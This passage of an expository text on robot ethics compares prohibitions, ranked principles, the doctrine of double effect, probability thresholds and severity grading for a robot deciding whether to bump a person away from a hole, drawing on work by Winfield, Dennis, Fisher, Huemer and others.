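Like the lowest-probability rule, the filter doesn't distinguish small harms from grave ones. Brushing someone's sleeve and crushing her against a wall both break the rule "never touch a person". If the robot had to choose between them, the rule would give it no basis for preferring to brush the sleeve.

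A list of forbidden acts permits any harmful act it leaves out. A rule against touching people, for example, doesn't stop a robot from pushing a loaded trolley into someone. The designers can add a rule about trolleys, but they can't foresee every object. They could instead forbid everything they haven't approved, as the governor does by requiring an obligation before any attack. That works for firing missiles, which should be rare, but a delivery robot could hardly move if it needed a specific reason for each movement.

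A more general rule, "do no harm", would cover the trolley because it applies to every act, listed or not. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) proposes this rule as one of the basic elements of an ethics for robots, especially in healthcare, and describes the challenges of putting it into practice. To check for harm, a robot needs information about what harms people, whereas it can check for contact with a distance sensor.

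Finally, the robot can't explain why an act is wrong. The governor stores a description and a legal source with each prohibition, so the operator can see which rule blocked an attack. This is useful, but it only cites the rule. Robots shouldn't touch people mainly because contact can hurt them and because people generally want to decide who touches them. Someone who knows these reasons can see that the first supports the bump at the hole, where contact would probably prevent a worse injury. A robot that has only the rule can't recognize when the reason for it no longer applies, or when the same reason covers a new case, such as the trolley.

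### Choosing the least unethical plan

One solution is to rank the rules, so that the robot can still compare its options when every option breaks a rule. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a robot that can intercept a person walking toward danger and uses Asimov's laws to rank its possible tasks. Under the First Law, one task is better than another if it keeps the person further from danger, so the law is no longer a ban.

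They tested the program by model checking, which explores every possible run of a program instead of a sample. The checker gave the program two or three tasks at a time and tried every way the tasks could compare under the laws. It confirmed that the robot chose a task that broke the Third Law only when every alternative broke the First or the Second.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, had already verified a more general version, an agent that picks the most ethical plan available even if every plan breaks some principle. They tried it on an uncrewed aircraft. Each plan comes with a list of the principles it would break, which the designers have ranked by seriousness. Dennis's slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, give the rule for comparing two plans. The agent ignores any principle that both plans break and looks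 at the most serious one left on each side. It chooses the plan whose worst remaining breach is less serious or, if the worst breaches are equally serious, the plan with fewer breaches.

In her example, an aircraft can turn left, which damages the aircraft and airport equipment; turn right, which damages the aircraft and risks hitting people; or continue, which risks hitting a crewed aircraft. Both turns damage the aircraft, so that damage doesn't affect the choice between them. The remaining difference is between damaging airport equipment and risking hitting people, and the aircraft turns left.

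Another scenario was an emergency landing, with four principles ranked from most to least serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property. The possible landing sites were an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The researchers varied which sites were available and checked, for example, that the aircraft landed on the road only when there was no empty field.

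The proof covers only what the agent believes, so if the agent wrongly believes a field is empty, it can land on someone while following its policy perfectly.

The robot at the hole can use the same method with two principles, "let nobody fall" and the less serious "touch nobody". If a plan breaks a principle whenever a breach is possible, standing still breaks only the first principle, while stepping in breaks both, because she still falls with probability 0.05. The method ignores the breach that both plans share, so only the bump counts and the robot stands still. If only outcomes with a probability of at least 0.5 count, standing still breaks the first principle and stepping in breaks only the second, so the robot steps in. A model checker would confirm in both cases that the robot had followed its policy.

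Ranking the principles lets a robot choose when every option is forbidden, and it lets designers list a fall as something to prevent, whoever causes it. But each principle covers a wide range of harms, so a bruise and a death both count as harming people. Because a more serious principle always takes priority, the aircraft would choose any amount of property damage over slightly injuring one sheep.

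### Harm as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect is a more permissive kind of rule. It comes from Catholic theology and concerns acts that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, allow such an act if:

- no rule forbids the act itself;
- the good outweighs the bad by more than a set amount;
- the agent intends at least one good effect and none of the bad ones;
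- the bad effects are not a means of achieving the good ones.

They add the condition that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but leave it out of their program because the reasoning it requires is too hard to compute.

The condition about means distinguishes the doctrine from simply adding up results. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test this condition by removing the people and objects involved in the bad effect and checking whether the good effect still happens. If it does, the harm was a side effect; otherwise it was a means.

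They applied the test to two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first version, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. If that person is removed from the description, the trolley still changes tracks and the two still survive. His death is therefore a side effect, and the program allows the switch. In the second version, the agent can push someone in front of the trolley, which stops it and kills him. Without him, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means and the program forbids the push. Both acts kill one person and save two, and both meet all the other conditions.

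Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite experiments in which many people gave answers that fitted the doctrine, whatever their ethical outlook and background. This is a reason to expect people to find its verdicts acceptable. They also cite a study in which people judged a robot in such a dilemma differently from a human, so results about human agents may not apply to robots.

A robot at the hole would have trouble running this program in time. Winfield's wheeled robot had only half a second for each decision, but simulating one of the trolley scenes took up to 1.1 seconds, and the logical checks for both took about another second in total. Those scenes were simple enough to describe in fewer than forty formulae. The program also had no way to handle uncertainty.

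It also needs information about what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a dog or a human. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Under the doctrine, only the other car acted permissibly, although both cars moved identically. In the trolley simulations, the researchers told the program that the agent ought to save the two people, and it inferred the intention from that. They concede that if a system's inner workings were hidden, people could check it this way only by trusting its reports of its own intentions.

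### The hole in HERA

HERA, short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents, is a software library that checks an action against several ethical principles, including double effect. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) represents a situation as a set of true-or-false variables, with rules for which variables cause which others and a number for how good or bad each variable is. It counts one event as a means to another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

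The worked case needs some simplification to fit this format, because the model has no probabilities. Suppose that she certainly falls if the robot stands still, and that if it steps in, it bumps her and the bump stops her. The bump has a value of −4 and staying out of the hole has a value of +10. Under HERA's five conditions, stepping in comes out as follows:

| Condition | Result for stepping in |
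|---|---|
| The act itself is good or neutral | Met: moving sideways is neutral |
| The agent intends nothing bad | Met: it intends only that she stay out of the hole |
| The agent intends something good | Met |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | Not met: without the bump she would not stop |
| The effects are good overall | Met: −4 + 10 = 6 |

The doctrine forbids intervening if the collision is what stops her. If she stopped because she saw the robot, and it then bumped her because it couldn't brake in time, the bump would be a side effect, since she would have stayed out of the hole without it. The doctrine would then permit intervening. The robot may have no way of predicting whether she will stop because she sees it or because it hits her.

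The verdict also depends on how the modeller describes the situation. The modeller can split the bump into contact, which is neutral and stops her, and a bruise, which is bad and follows from the contact. She would stop even without the bruise, so the bruise is a side effect. Stepping in then passes every condition, although the situation itself hasn't changed.

Dennis and Fisher met this problem in a smart-home program that was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate people during a fire at night. They had given "the lights are on" a value of −1 because it uses electricity. People needed light to find their way out, so a bad outcome was a means to their safety, and the doctrine ruled out the evacuation even though safety was worth +10. The developers disagreed about how to resolve this. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights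 being on, which is the same change as separating the bruise from the contact.

That change saves the people in the house, but a designer could excuse almost anything in the same way. In the trolley case, he could separate "the man's body stops the trolley" from "the man dies" and call the death a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test is harder to evade because it removes the man altogether. In the hole case, however, their test would remove the person the robot is trying to save. They acknowledge that its results stop being intuitive when both effects involve the same objects.

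A defender of double effect could object that the condition about means is meant for cases where someone is used for the sake of others, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley, whereas the robot bumps a person for her own sake. HERA's models can't represent this difference because they contain events but no people. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since applying some principles requires distinguishing between someone who is only harmed and someone who is also compensated.

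A later addition to HERA comes closer. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) turns Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means into a program. The program checks separately whether a named person is treated as a means and whether she is treated as an end (someone who matters for her own sake). The robot at the hole may use the bump to stop the person, but her safety is also its goal, so this rule would probably let it step in.

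In HERA's models, refraining from action has no direct consequences, so the conditions of double effect give the robot no grounds for treating standing still as wrong. Lindner and colleagues list refraining as "not applicable" in their table of results, though they call it permissible when discussing the trolley problem. If the doctrine forbids stepping in but not standing still, the robot stands still, as it would under the rule "never touch a person".

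HERA gives better reasons. The project's robot, IMMANUEL, can tell a user that lying is impermissible because it would use a bad means, which is more informative than citing a ban on lying. But someone has to build the causal model first, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that the robot cannot revise it when it gets new information or enters a new environment.

### The case for prohibitions

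These gaps matter less when people mainly worry about what the robot itself might do to them. Someone who knows that a robot never touches people can walk past it without wondering what it has calculated about her. A robot that weighs outcomes may bump her because of a hazard she hasn't noticed, or because it misclassified a shadow as a hole, an error that would hurt nobody if the robot were forbidden to touch people.

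Engineers can also check prohibitions before a robot operates near people. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt Winfield's hole scenario on a five-by-five grid, with two people in danger, and ran a model checker on it. Their robot compared severities instead of only following rules, but the results still show what such a check can establish. The checker confirmed that if the robot believed a person was in danger and had a safe path to her, she never fell, but it could not confirm that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. Real pavements have far more possible states to check than this grid, which is one reason to prefer rules that refer to only a few facts, such as the distance to the nearest person.

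A program can pass the check and still have bad rules, because the check only shows that it follows them. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to argue that having the people affected read and approve the rules is not enough. The model looked straightforward, and they think many people would have approved it without noticing that nobody would get out. They recommend also testing specific scenarios, such as whether the system always evacuates people during a fire.

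The strongest argument for prohibitions is that they protect a person from being harmed for others' benefit. Suppose three people are walking toward the hole, and the robot can stop them only by shoving a bystander into it so that they see him fall. If only severity counts, one fall scores 10 and three score 30, so a robot that minimises the total shoves him in. A robot that follows the rule "never push a person" doesn't shove him, however many people would otherwise fall.

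Double effect also gives him some of this protection, since his fall would be a means of stopping the others. But that protection can depend on what would have happened anyway. In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, an overloaded boat will sink with four people aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest overboard. HERA permits this under double effect because the heaviest person would drown anyway if the boat sank, so throwing him in does not count as the cause of his death. An absolute ban on throwing people overboard would protect him from being thrown in, but all four would drown.

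How strict the rules should be may depend on where the robot works. Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, suggests that robots in most civilian settings should improve things for most of the people involved without making anyone worse off. In disasters and war, he would allow less strict principles such as double effect and, in very rare cases, maximizing the total good. The civilian rule would clearly protect the bystander, but it is less clear whether it would allow the bump, because half the time the person would have stayed out of the hole without the robot's help.

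## Prohibitions when no outcome is certain

A filter that enforces "never touch a person" must identify which movements would touch someone, but a robot near people can usually estimate only the probability of contact. If it represents a pedestrian's position with a bell curve, every movement has some chance of hitting her, because the curve never reaches zero. Standing still also risks contact, because she may walk into the robot. A rule against taking any chance of touching people would therefore forbid everything the robot could do.

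The opposite reading, that the rule covers only movements certain to touch someone, also fails. The same curve never gives a probability of exactly 1, so the rule would never apply, and the robot could drive at a person even with a 99.9% chance of hitting her.

People who believe in absolute prohibitions, which apply whatever an act's results, face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which is plainly permissible despite a small risk of killing a pedestrian. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks how such a prohibition should treat an action that only might be of the prohibited kind. Forbidding the action at any probability above zero demands too much, and forbidding it only at certainty makes the prohibition pointless. The remaining option is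 to set a threshold probability above which the prohibition applies.

Double effect forbids intended harm, but a robot that follows it would still need a probability threshold. An agent might be certain of its own intentions, and designers can look up a robot's goals in its program. But Huemer points out that a ban on intentionally harming innocent people also depends on whether a given person is innocent, which can be uncertain. At the hole, HERA's verdict depends on whether the person stops because of the collision, which is also uncertain.

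### The probability limit

Engineers generally choose a threshold. In its simplest form, a probability limit is

P(collision) ≤ δ

where P(collision) is the robot's estimate of the chance that an action leads to a collision, and δ is a value that the designers choose. If δ is 0.01, the robot may consider only actions with a collision probability of 1% or less. It then picks the best of these by some other standard, often how quickly they bring it to its goal.

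The limit rules out any action with a higher collision probability, even one that would save a life. Below the limit, the probability affects the final choice only if the designers also give it some weight. Otherwise, a robot would prefer a route with a 0.9% chance of a collision to one with a 0.1% chance if the riskier route were slightly faster.

Huemer calls this structure lexical priority, meaning that one consideration outweighs any amount of another, just as the first letter of a word takes precedence over the second in dictionary order. A robot that obeys δ makes choices with this structure even if its engineers think of δ as a tolerance rather than a moral principle. Objections to thresholds in ethics may therefore apply to robots too.

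### Small risks add up

A limit on each step doesn't limit the risk of a whole journey. Suppose a robot chooses a new movement every half second, and each movement has a 1% chance of causing a collision, independently of the others. After 200 steps, or 100 seconds, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The robot has obeyed a 1% limit at every step and has an 87% chance of hitting someone in under two minutes.

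The figure would usually be lower in practice. A robot that looks ten seconds ahead every half second may count the same possible collision in twenty successive checks, and it can still change course before the collision happens. The steps are also not independent. If the robot is wrong about where someone is standing, it is probably wrong for several steps in a row. In the extreme case, a single error decides the outcome of all 200 steps, and the total stays at 1%. Depending on how the steps are related, 200 risks of 1% can add up to anything from 1% to 100%, so the risk of the whole journey can't be worked out from the limit on each step alone.

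Designers can instead limit the chance of at least one collision during the whole task and divide that limit among the steps. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. So if the limits on the steps add up to 1%, the chance of a collision during the task is at most 1%.

With equal shares, each of the 200 steps gets 0.01 / 200 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Equal shares are wasteful if the robot spends most of the journey in an empty corridor. Suppose it passes a person during only ten of the steps. The designers could allow one in a million for each of the other 190, which uses up 0.00019. That leaves 0.00981 for the ten steps near a person, or about one in 1,000 each, nearly twenty times the equal share. A planner can search for the division that gets the robot to its goal fastest.

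Someone must also decide what counts as a task. A robot that makes twenty deliveries a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a collision, has an 18% chance of at least one collision on any given day.

### The two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a similar problem. Two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. His moral theory requires him to shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but absolutely forbids shooting one who doesn't know about the danger. He can't tell which kind either skier is.

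Suppose he may shoot a skier if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10%, and there are two skiers, each with an independent 8% chance of being innocent. Then he may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92 × 0.92, or about 15%, so he must not shoot both.

The marksman could reply that he should judge each shot separately. Jackson and Smith therefore add that he is skilled enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act has a 15% chance of killing an innocent person, so under the threshold he may not do it, although he may kill the same two people with two bullets.

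A robot that limits the chance of a collision in each step can behave in the same way. Suppose the limit is 1%, and passing a person carries a 0.8% chance of hitting her. If two people are standing well apart in a corridor, the robot passes them in different steps, each within the limit. If they are standing opposite each other, it has to pass both in one step, and the chance of at least one collision is about 1.6%. The robot then turns back, even though the danger to each person is the same in both cases.

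Whether a movement satisfies the limit also depends on the length of a step. If the designers shorten the step from half a second to a quarter, the chance of a collision in each step falls by roughly half, and a movement that broke the limit may now satisfy it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, similarly objects that when a theory ignores possibilities below some probability, its result depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

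Huemer argues that thresholds violate a plausible principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The principle is that if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb with two wires, where cutting either wire alone would defuse it but cutting both would set it off. The principle applies to the skiers because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

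### Limiting the whole sequence

The marksman could apply the threshold to all his acts together, so that the first shot uses up most of the permitted risk and makes the second wrong. Huemer thinks this approach, which is the same as the engineers' limit on a whole task, fails when there are many acts. Suppose the threshold for punishing an innocent person is 10%, and courts convict only if the chance of innocence is below one in 10,000, a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials, they will still almost certainly convict someone innocent, so a threshold that covers the whole sequence forbids nearly any criminal justice system for a large society.

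It is also unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If it includes other juries' convictions, each new jury must demand stronger proof than the last. If it includes only a jury's own convictions, one jury might need a 95% probability of guilt to convict while another needs 99%, because the second has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent.

Both problems carry over to robots. If each robot has its own daily risk allowance, a robot that has used most of it by noon must keep further away from a pedestrian than one that has just left the depot, for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian. A shared allowance is less strange for robots than for juries, since one company runs the whole fleet and can plan for it in advance. But the allowance for each delivery then shrinks as the fleet grows. If 1,000 robots each make twenty deliveries a day and the company wants at most a 1%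 chance of any collision in a year, the risk of collision on each delivery can be at most about one in 730 million. No plausible amount of testing among real pedestrians could show that a robot meets that limit.

Whoever sets the limit for a fleet will probably have to accept that its robots will hit some people. Accepting this is reasonable for low-speed bumps, but hard to reconcile with an absolute prohibition on hitting people.

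### A separate limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds by basing the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to, so the threshold applies to each person separately. The chance that a given skier is innocent and will be killed is only 8%, which is below the threshold, so the marksman may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two.

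Robots often calculate a collision probability for each person before combining the probabilities, so a limit per person is easy to add. The robot in the corridor could pass the two people in either arrangement, because neither person would face more than a 0.8% chance of being hit. Risks that other people had faced that day would also not change how the robot had to treat a pedestrian.

However, Huemer points out that the original problem returns when the same person faces several risks. He considers such cases rarer, but they are common in a warehouse. If a robot passes the same worker 200 times in a shift, with an independent 0.8% chance of hitting her each time, it has an 80% chance of hitting her at least once. A limit on the risk of each pass would allow all 200 passes. To protect her, the designers would have to add up the risks to her over the shift, and the robot would have to recognise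 her each time.

Huemer's other objection concerns large numbers of people. A soldier in a just war can end it, and save many more lives than he takes, by any of three tactics. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, all of whom are innocent with a probability of 10%. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10% per person forbids only shooting the one man. It allows him to destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying.

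A similar case arises for a robot whose limit is a 1% chance of hitting any one person. The robot may not pass a single pedestrian if its chance of hitting her is 1.1%, but it may drive through a crowd of 200 people with a 0.5% chance of hitting each of them. If those risks are independent, its chance of hitting at least one person in the crowd is about 63%. A designer could prevent this by also limiting the total risk, but that would bring back the problem of the two skiers.

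### From many small risks to a certain harm

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, argues that each choice should be judged separately. On his account, a marksman who kills both skiers with one bullet has made two choices and carried them out with a single movement. Using one bullet is then no different from using two, as long as the marksman could also have shot either skier alone. If he can only shoot both or neither, he faces one choice with a 15% risk, which the threshold forbids. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive. On this view, whether a robot may drive between two people would depend on whether it could have passed each of them separately.

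He accepts this drawback because he thinks the alternatives are worse, and he uses a chain of cases to show why. If it is permissible to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then a thousand people may each take such a risk independently, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is 0.99996. Presumably, one person may also take the same thousand risks over a lifetime, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons or a master button that triggers them all. In the next case, only the master button exists. Then the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die. Finally, the person pressing the button learns their names. She would then be knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolute prohibition forbids.

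Tarsney thinks an absolutist should resist at the point where the separate buttons disappear, because a thousand choices have become one. A company that installs the same control software on a thousand robots has arguably passed that point. Each robot takes its own small risks, but the company makes one decision about δ and can predict roughly how many people the fleet will hit.

### Choosing the number

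Even if these problems had solutions, someone would have to choose the threshold δ. The encyclopedia's entry on moral uncertainty reports the objection that any threshold is arbitrary, since it is hard to say why 0.1% should be acceptable and 0.2% not. This arbitrariness matters less for a robot than for a moral theory, because a limit that everyone knows and officials can check is useful even if its exact value is somewhat arbitrary, as with a speed limit of 30. The designers still need a reason to choose something near 1% and not 20%.

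Tarsney derives one threshold from a principle that rules out an option if an alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose a man is unsure whether he promised to help a friend paint her house, and he would rather go to a game. If he takes promises to be absolute, keeping one is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. If he made no promise, painting and going to the game both rank between those two, with the game slightly better.

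Suppose the probability that he promised is 0.5. Only painting can lead to the best outcome, and it can't lead to the worst. The next level down is going to the game when he made no promise, and each option has a 0.5 chance of turning out at least that well. Painting is therefore at least as likely as the game to reach any given level, so he should paint. If the probability is 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of turning out at least as well as a game with no promise, and painting has only a 0.49 chance, so the principle no longer rules out the game.

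This gives a threshold of 0.5 in the simplest cases, which is far too lax for a robot that might injure someone. Tarsney says that a judge should not ignore a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and he allows for stricter principles. But he notes that making the threshold depend on how serious the wrong would be pushes the theory toward weighing probability against seriousness.

Huemer recommends this. If the weight against an act that is certain to be wrong is W, the weight against it when the probability of its being wrong is p is p × W. Two risks of 0.8% then count twice as much as one, whether the people are standing opposite each other or apart. *In Dubious Battle*, a paper on the ethics of killing under uncertainty, likewise rejects thresholds in favour of a broader decision-theoretic approach. The drawback is that no prohibition remains absolute. With finite weights, a large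 enough benefit could justify shoving a bystander into the hole.

A compromise described in the encyclopedia keeps some prohibitions absolute when the wrong is certain. Suppose the value of saving lives grows with each life saved but never exceeds 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. A risk of up to 10% can be acceptable if it saves enough people, because 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. This explains the threshold, but the explanation depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. The compromise also requires each additional life saved to count for less than the last, which many people would find hard to accept.

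### Probability limits at the hole

In the worked case, the result depends on which outcome the designers limit.

| Limit | Stand still | Step into her path | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching her: at most 1% | 0: allowed | At least 0.9: excluded | Stand still |
| A fall: at most 10% | 0.5: excluded | 0.05: allowed | Step in |
| A fall: at most 1% | 0.5: excluded | 0.05: excluded | Nothing |
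| Any harm: at most 10% | 0.5: excluded | 0.95: excluded | Nothing |

With a 1% limit on touching her, the robot does what it would do under the rule "never touch a person". With a 10% limit on falls, it steps in, which reduces the chance of a fall from 50% to 5%. If the designers tighten the limit on falls to 1%, they exclude both actions, regardless of how far each exceeds it. If the robot then stops by default, the chance of a fall is ten times what it was under the looser limit.

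Setting both a 1% limit on touching and a 10% limit on falls also leaves no permitted action. The designers could tell the robot to exceed the limits by as little as possible. Standing still exceeds the limit on falls by 0.4, while stepping in exceeds the limit on touching by at least 0.89, so the robot would stand still. The designers could also have it multiply each excess by the severity of the outcome, but this brings back the severity numbers that the limits were supposed to replace. If the bump is the only way the robot touches her, standing still would score 0.4 × 10 = 4 and stepping in 0.89 × 4 = 3.56, so the robot would step in instead.

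The limits imply a judgement of severity. If the designers would accept a 1% chance of a bump, which has an expected badness of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, then by the same standard they should accept only a 0.4% chance of a fall. Limits of 1% on bumps and 10% on falls would suggest that they consider a bump worse than a fall, unless they think a robot bears more responsibility for what it does than for what it fails to prevent. Geisslinger's planner for self-driving cars makes severity explicit by setting a maximum acceptable risk instead of limiting the collision probability alone.

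A limit on the total probability of collision treats all collisions alike, but some evidence suggests that people don't. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users, telling them that any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision, but when the cars on either side carried different numbers of passengers, participants on average moved the self-driving car closer to the one with fewer. They did much the same when they imagined themselves riding in the self-driving car, accepting a higher chance of a collision to make the deadliest one less likely. Participants were responding to pictures, and no one was in real danger. Still, a rule that only keeps a robot's total collision probability below δ does not require the robot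 to make the same adjustment.

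## Grading how bad outcomes are

Designers who set different probability limits for falls and bumps have already taken a view on how much worse a fall is. They can state that view openly by grading each outcome, as Winfield's group did with 0, 4 and 10. Their grades were rough. The 2014 paper treats 10 as fatal, while *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) labels the ends of the scale "completely safe" and "very dangerous". This roughness didn't matter when the robot only had to choose the least bad outcome, but it matters a lot once the robot combines the grades with probabilities.

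### Filtering actions by severity

In their 2015 study, Dennis and colleagues rewrote Winfield's rule as a small programming language for consequence engines. The designer supplies a map that gives each outcome a whole number for its severity, and an order of priority among those affected, here humans before robots. The engine then narrows down the available actions:

1. The simulator lists what would happen to the humans and to the robot under each action.
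2. For each action, the engine adds up the severities of everything that happens to the humans. It keeps only the actions with the lowest total.
3. Among those, it keeps the actions with the lowest total for the robot.
4. A separate routine picks whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its goal.

In Winfield's original scenario, only turning right passes the second step, with a score of 4 for the human. It also scores 4 for the robot, which would be safe if it turned left or stood still, but the engine discards those actions before it checks the robot's safety. If the human were safe whatever the robot did, all four actions would pass the second step, and the third would remove any that damaged the robot.

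The e-pucks in the laboratory instead gave each action a single score, a weighted sum of four things: how close it took the robot to its goal, whether it put the robot in danger, whether it put a "human" in danger, and how close it took the robot to the "humans". The robot chose the action with the highest score. A large enough gain on one item can therefore make up for a loss on another, whereas the filter never lets progress toward the goal make up for harm to a person. Dennis and colleagues point out that suitable weights can produce the same vetoes as the filter, and that Winfield's group had chosen such weights.

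### What the proofs covered

Because the engine consists of a few explicit rules, a model checker can examine it without a robot or arena. Dennis and colleagues gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. The checker covered all 65,536 possible cases. It proved that the engine selects an action that makes the human fall only if the other three actions would too. It also proved that if the selected action makes the robot fall, every alternative would make the human or the robot fall, or make the human collide with something.

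These proofs would still hold if the severity grades were 0, 1 and 2 instead of 0, 4 and 10, because an action without a fall would still score lower for the human than an action with one. The exact numbers matter when several people are involved, because the engine adds up the severities for everyone of the same type. Three bumps at 4 each total 12 and one fall scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall to avoid bumping three. If the designers had graded a bump 1, the engine would bump all three instead.

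On the five-by-five grid, one of the two people never fell, while the second fell with probability 0.71875. The severity map treats both people alike, so it can't explain the difference. The robot and the two people started in a column along one side, with the hole in the centre, and at each step each person had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole. The robot couldn't tell that anyone was in danger until someone had moved, so on its first turn it rated every safe square as equally ethical. The routine that picks the action closest to the goal then always sent it to the same far corner. From there, the hole lay between the robot and the second person whenever both people needed help.

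So the tie-breaking rule, which was supposed to be ethically neutral, determined who was rescued. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. The figure is also a poor guide to real robots because the environment was crude, and the robot could cross the whole grid in one step.

They list several other limits. The engine simulates one action at a time, so it can't detect when a harmless move will leave it with only harmful ones. It gives an outcome the same severity in every context. Because its order of priority is rigid, it can't allow a robot to come slightly too close to a person to avoid the robot's own destruction. It also can't work out its own priorities or severity numbers, so it relies on those it is given.

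### The same ranking, opposite choices

The engine does not take probabilities into account. In the worked case, a simulator that listed every possible outcome would list a fall for standing still, which scores 10, and both a bump and a fall for stepping in, which scores 14. The robot would therefore stand still, even though a fall is ten times as likely if it does.

Expected badness takes this difference into account:

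- Stand still: 0.5 × 10 = 5.0
- Step into her path: (0.9 × 4) + (0.05 × 10) = 3.6 + 0.5 = 4.1

The robot now steps in, only because a bump is graded as less bad than a fall. The lowest-probability rule and the prohibition on touching people both made it stand still.

It also depends on how much lower a bump is graded than a fall. The next table changes only the grade for a bump.

| Severity of a bump | Stand still | Step into her path | Choice |
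|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.4 | Step in |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.1 | Step in |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Tie |
| 6 | 5.0 | 5.9 | Stand still |

In every row, being unhurt is best, a bump is worse and a fall is worst. Two designers could agree on this ranking and still build robots that do opposite things, because one grades a bump 4 and the other grades it 6.

A ranking is enough only when one action does at least as well at every level of harm, as Tarsney's principle requires. If stepping in led to a bump with probability 0.4 and a fall with probability 0.05, the total chance of harm would be 0.45, lower than the 0.5 for standing still, and the chance of a fall would be lower too. Stepping in would then be better under any grades that respect the ranking. In the worked case, stepping in reduces the chance of a fall but raises the total chance of harm from 0.5 to 0.95, so someone has to decide how many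 bumps are as bad as one fall.

The grades matter only in proportion to each other, so 0, 40 and 100 lead to the same choices as 0, 4 and 10. With these probabilities, the robot should step in if a bump is less than half as bad as a fall.

Decision theorists define such ratios using gambles. Suppose a person must choose between a certain bump and some chance of falling into the hole. The questioner varies that chance until the person has no preference. If that happens at 40%, a bump is 0.4 times as bad as a fall for that person, or 4 on a scale where a fall is 10.

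By this test, the original scale makes little sense if 10 means death, because hardly anyone would accept a 40% chance of dying to avoid a low-speed bump. Suppose a bump is a thousandth as bad as a fatal fall, so its severity is 0.01. Stepping in then has an expected badness of 0.509, nearly all of it from the remaining chance of a fall. The robot would step in front of anyone whose chance of falling was above about 5.1%. If that chance were 6%, it would bump about ninety people for each fall it prevented. That may well be right for a mineshaft, but by the same calculation the robot would stay still if the hole were a shallow ditch, where a fall is barely worse than a bump.

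Errors in the probabilities can also reverse the choice. If a bump is graded 4, the robot steps in only when it estimates that standing still carries more than a 0.41 chance of a fall. A robot with time for only fifteen simulated runs would often make the wrong choice, even if its grades were perfect.

### Weighted sums and strict priorities

A robot has goals besides avoiding harm, and its designers must decide how much these matter relative to people's safety. A weighted sum sets how much of one consideration offsets a given amount of another. Suppose a delivery robot minimises expected badness plus 0.1 for each second of delay. A bump of severity 4 then counts as much as a 40-second delay, so the robot would accept a bump that was sure to happen if this saved a minute. Few designers would choose that deliberately, but it follows from the weight of 0.1.

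Designers can prevent such trades by setting the weights far apart. De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, made the penalty for a possible collision about ten times as large as the one for breaking traffic rules, so that the car wouldn't risk a collision to obey them. This works only if the smaller penalties can't add up to the larger one. The gap also gives less protection when harms are uncertain. A 1% chance of a bump has an expected badness of only 0.04, which in the delivery example is worth less than half a second.

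A strict order of priority avoids this problem because it has no exchange rate, but the robot then considers a lower priority only when its options tie on everything above it. Ties are common when severity is a whole number, as in the engine of Dennis and colleagues, but almost never happen with expected badness, which can take any value. A delivery robot that put people's safety strictly first would choose a route with an expected badness of 0.0412 over one with 0.0413 even if the safer route took an hour longer, and in a busy street it might never deliver anything.

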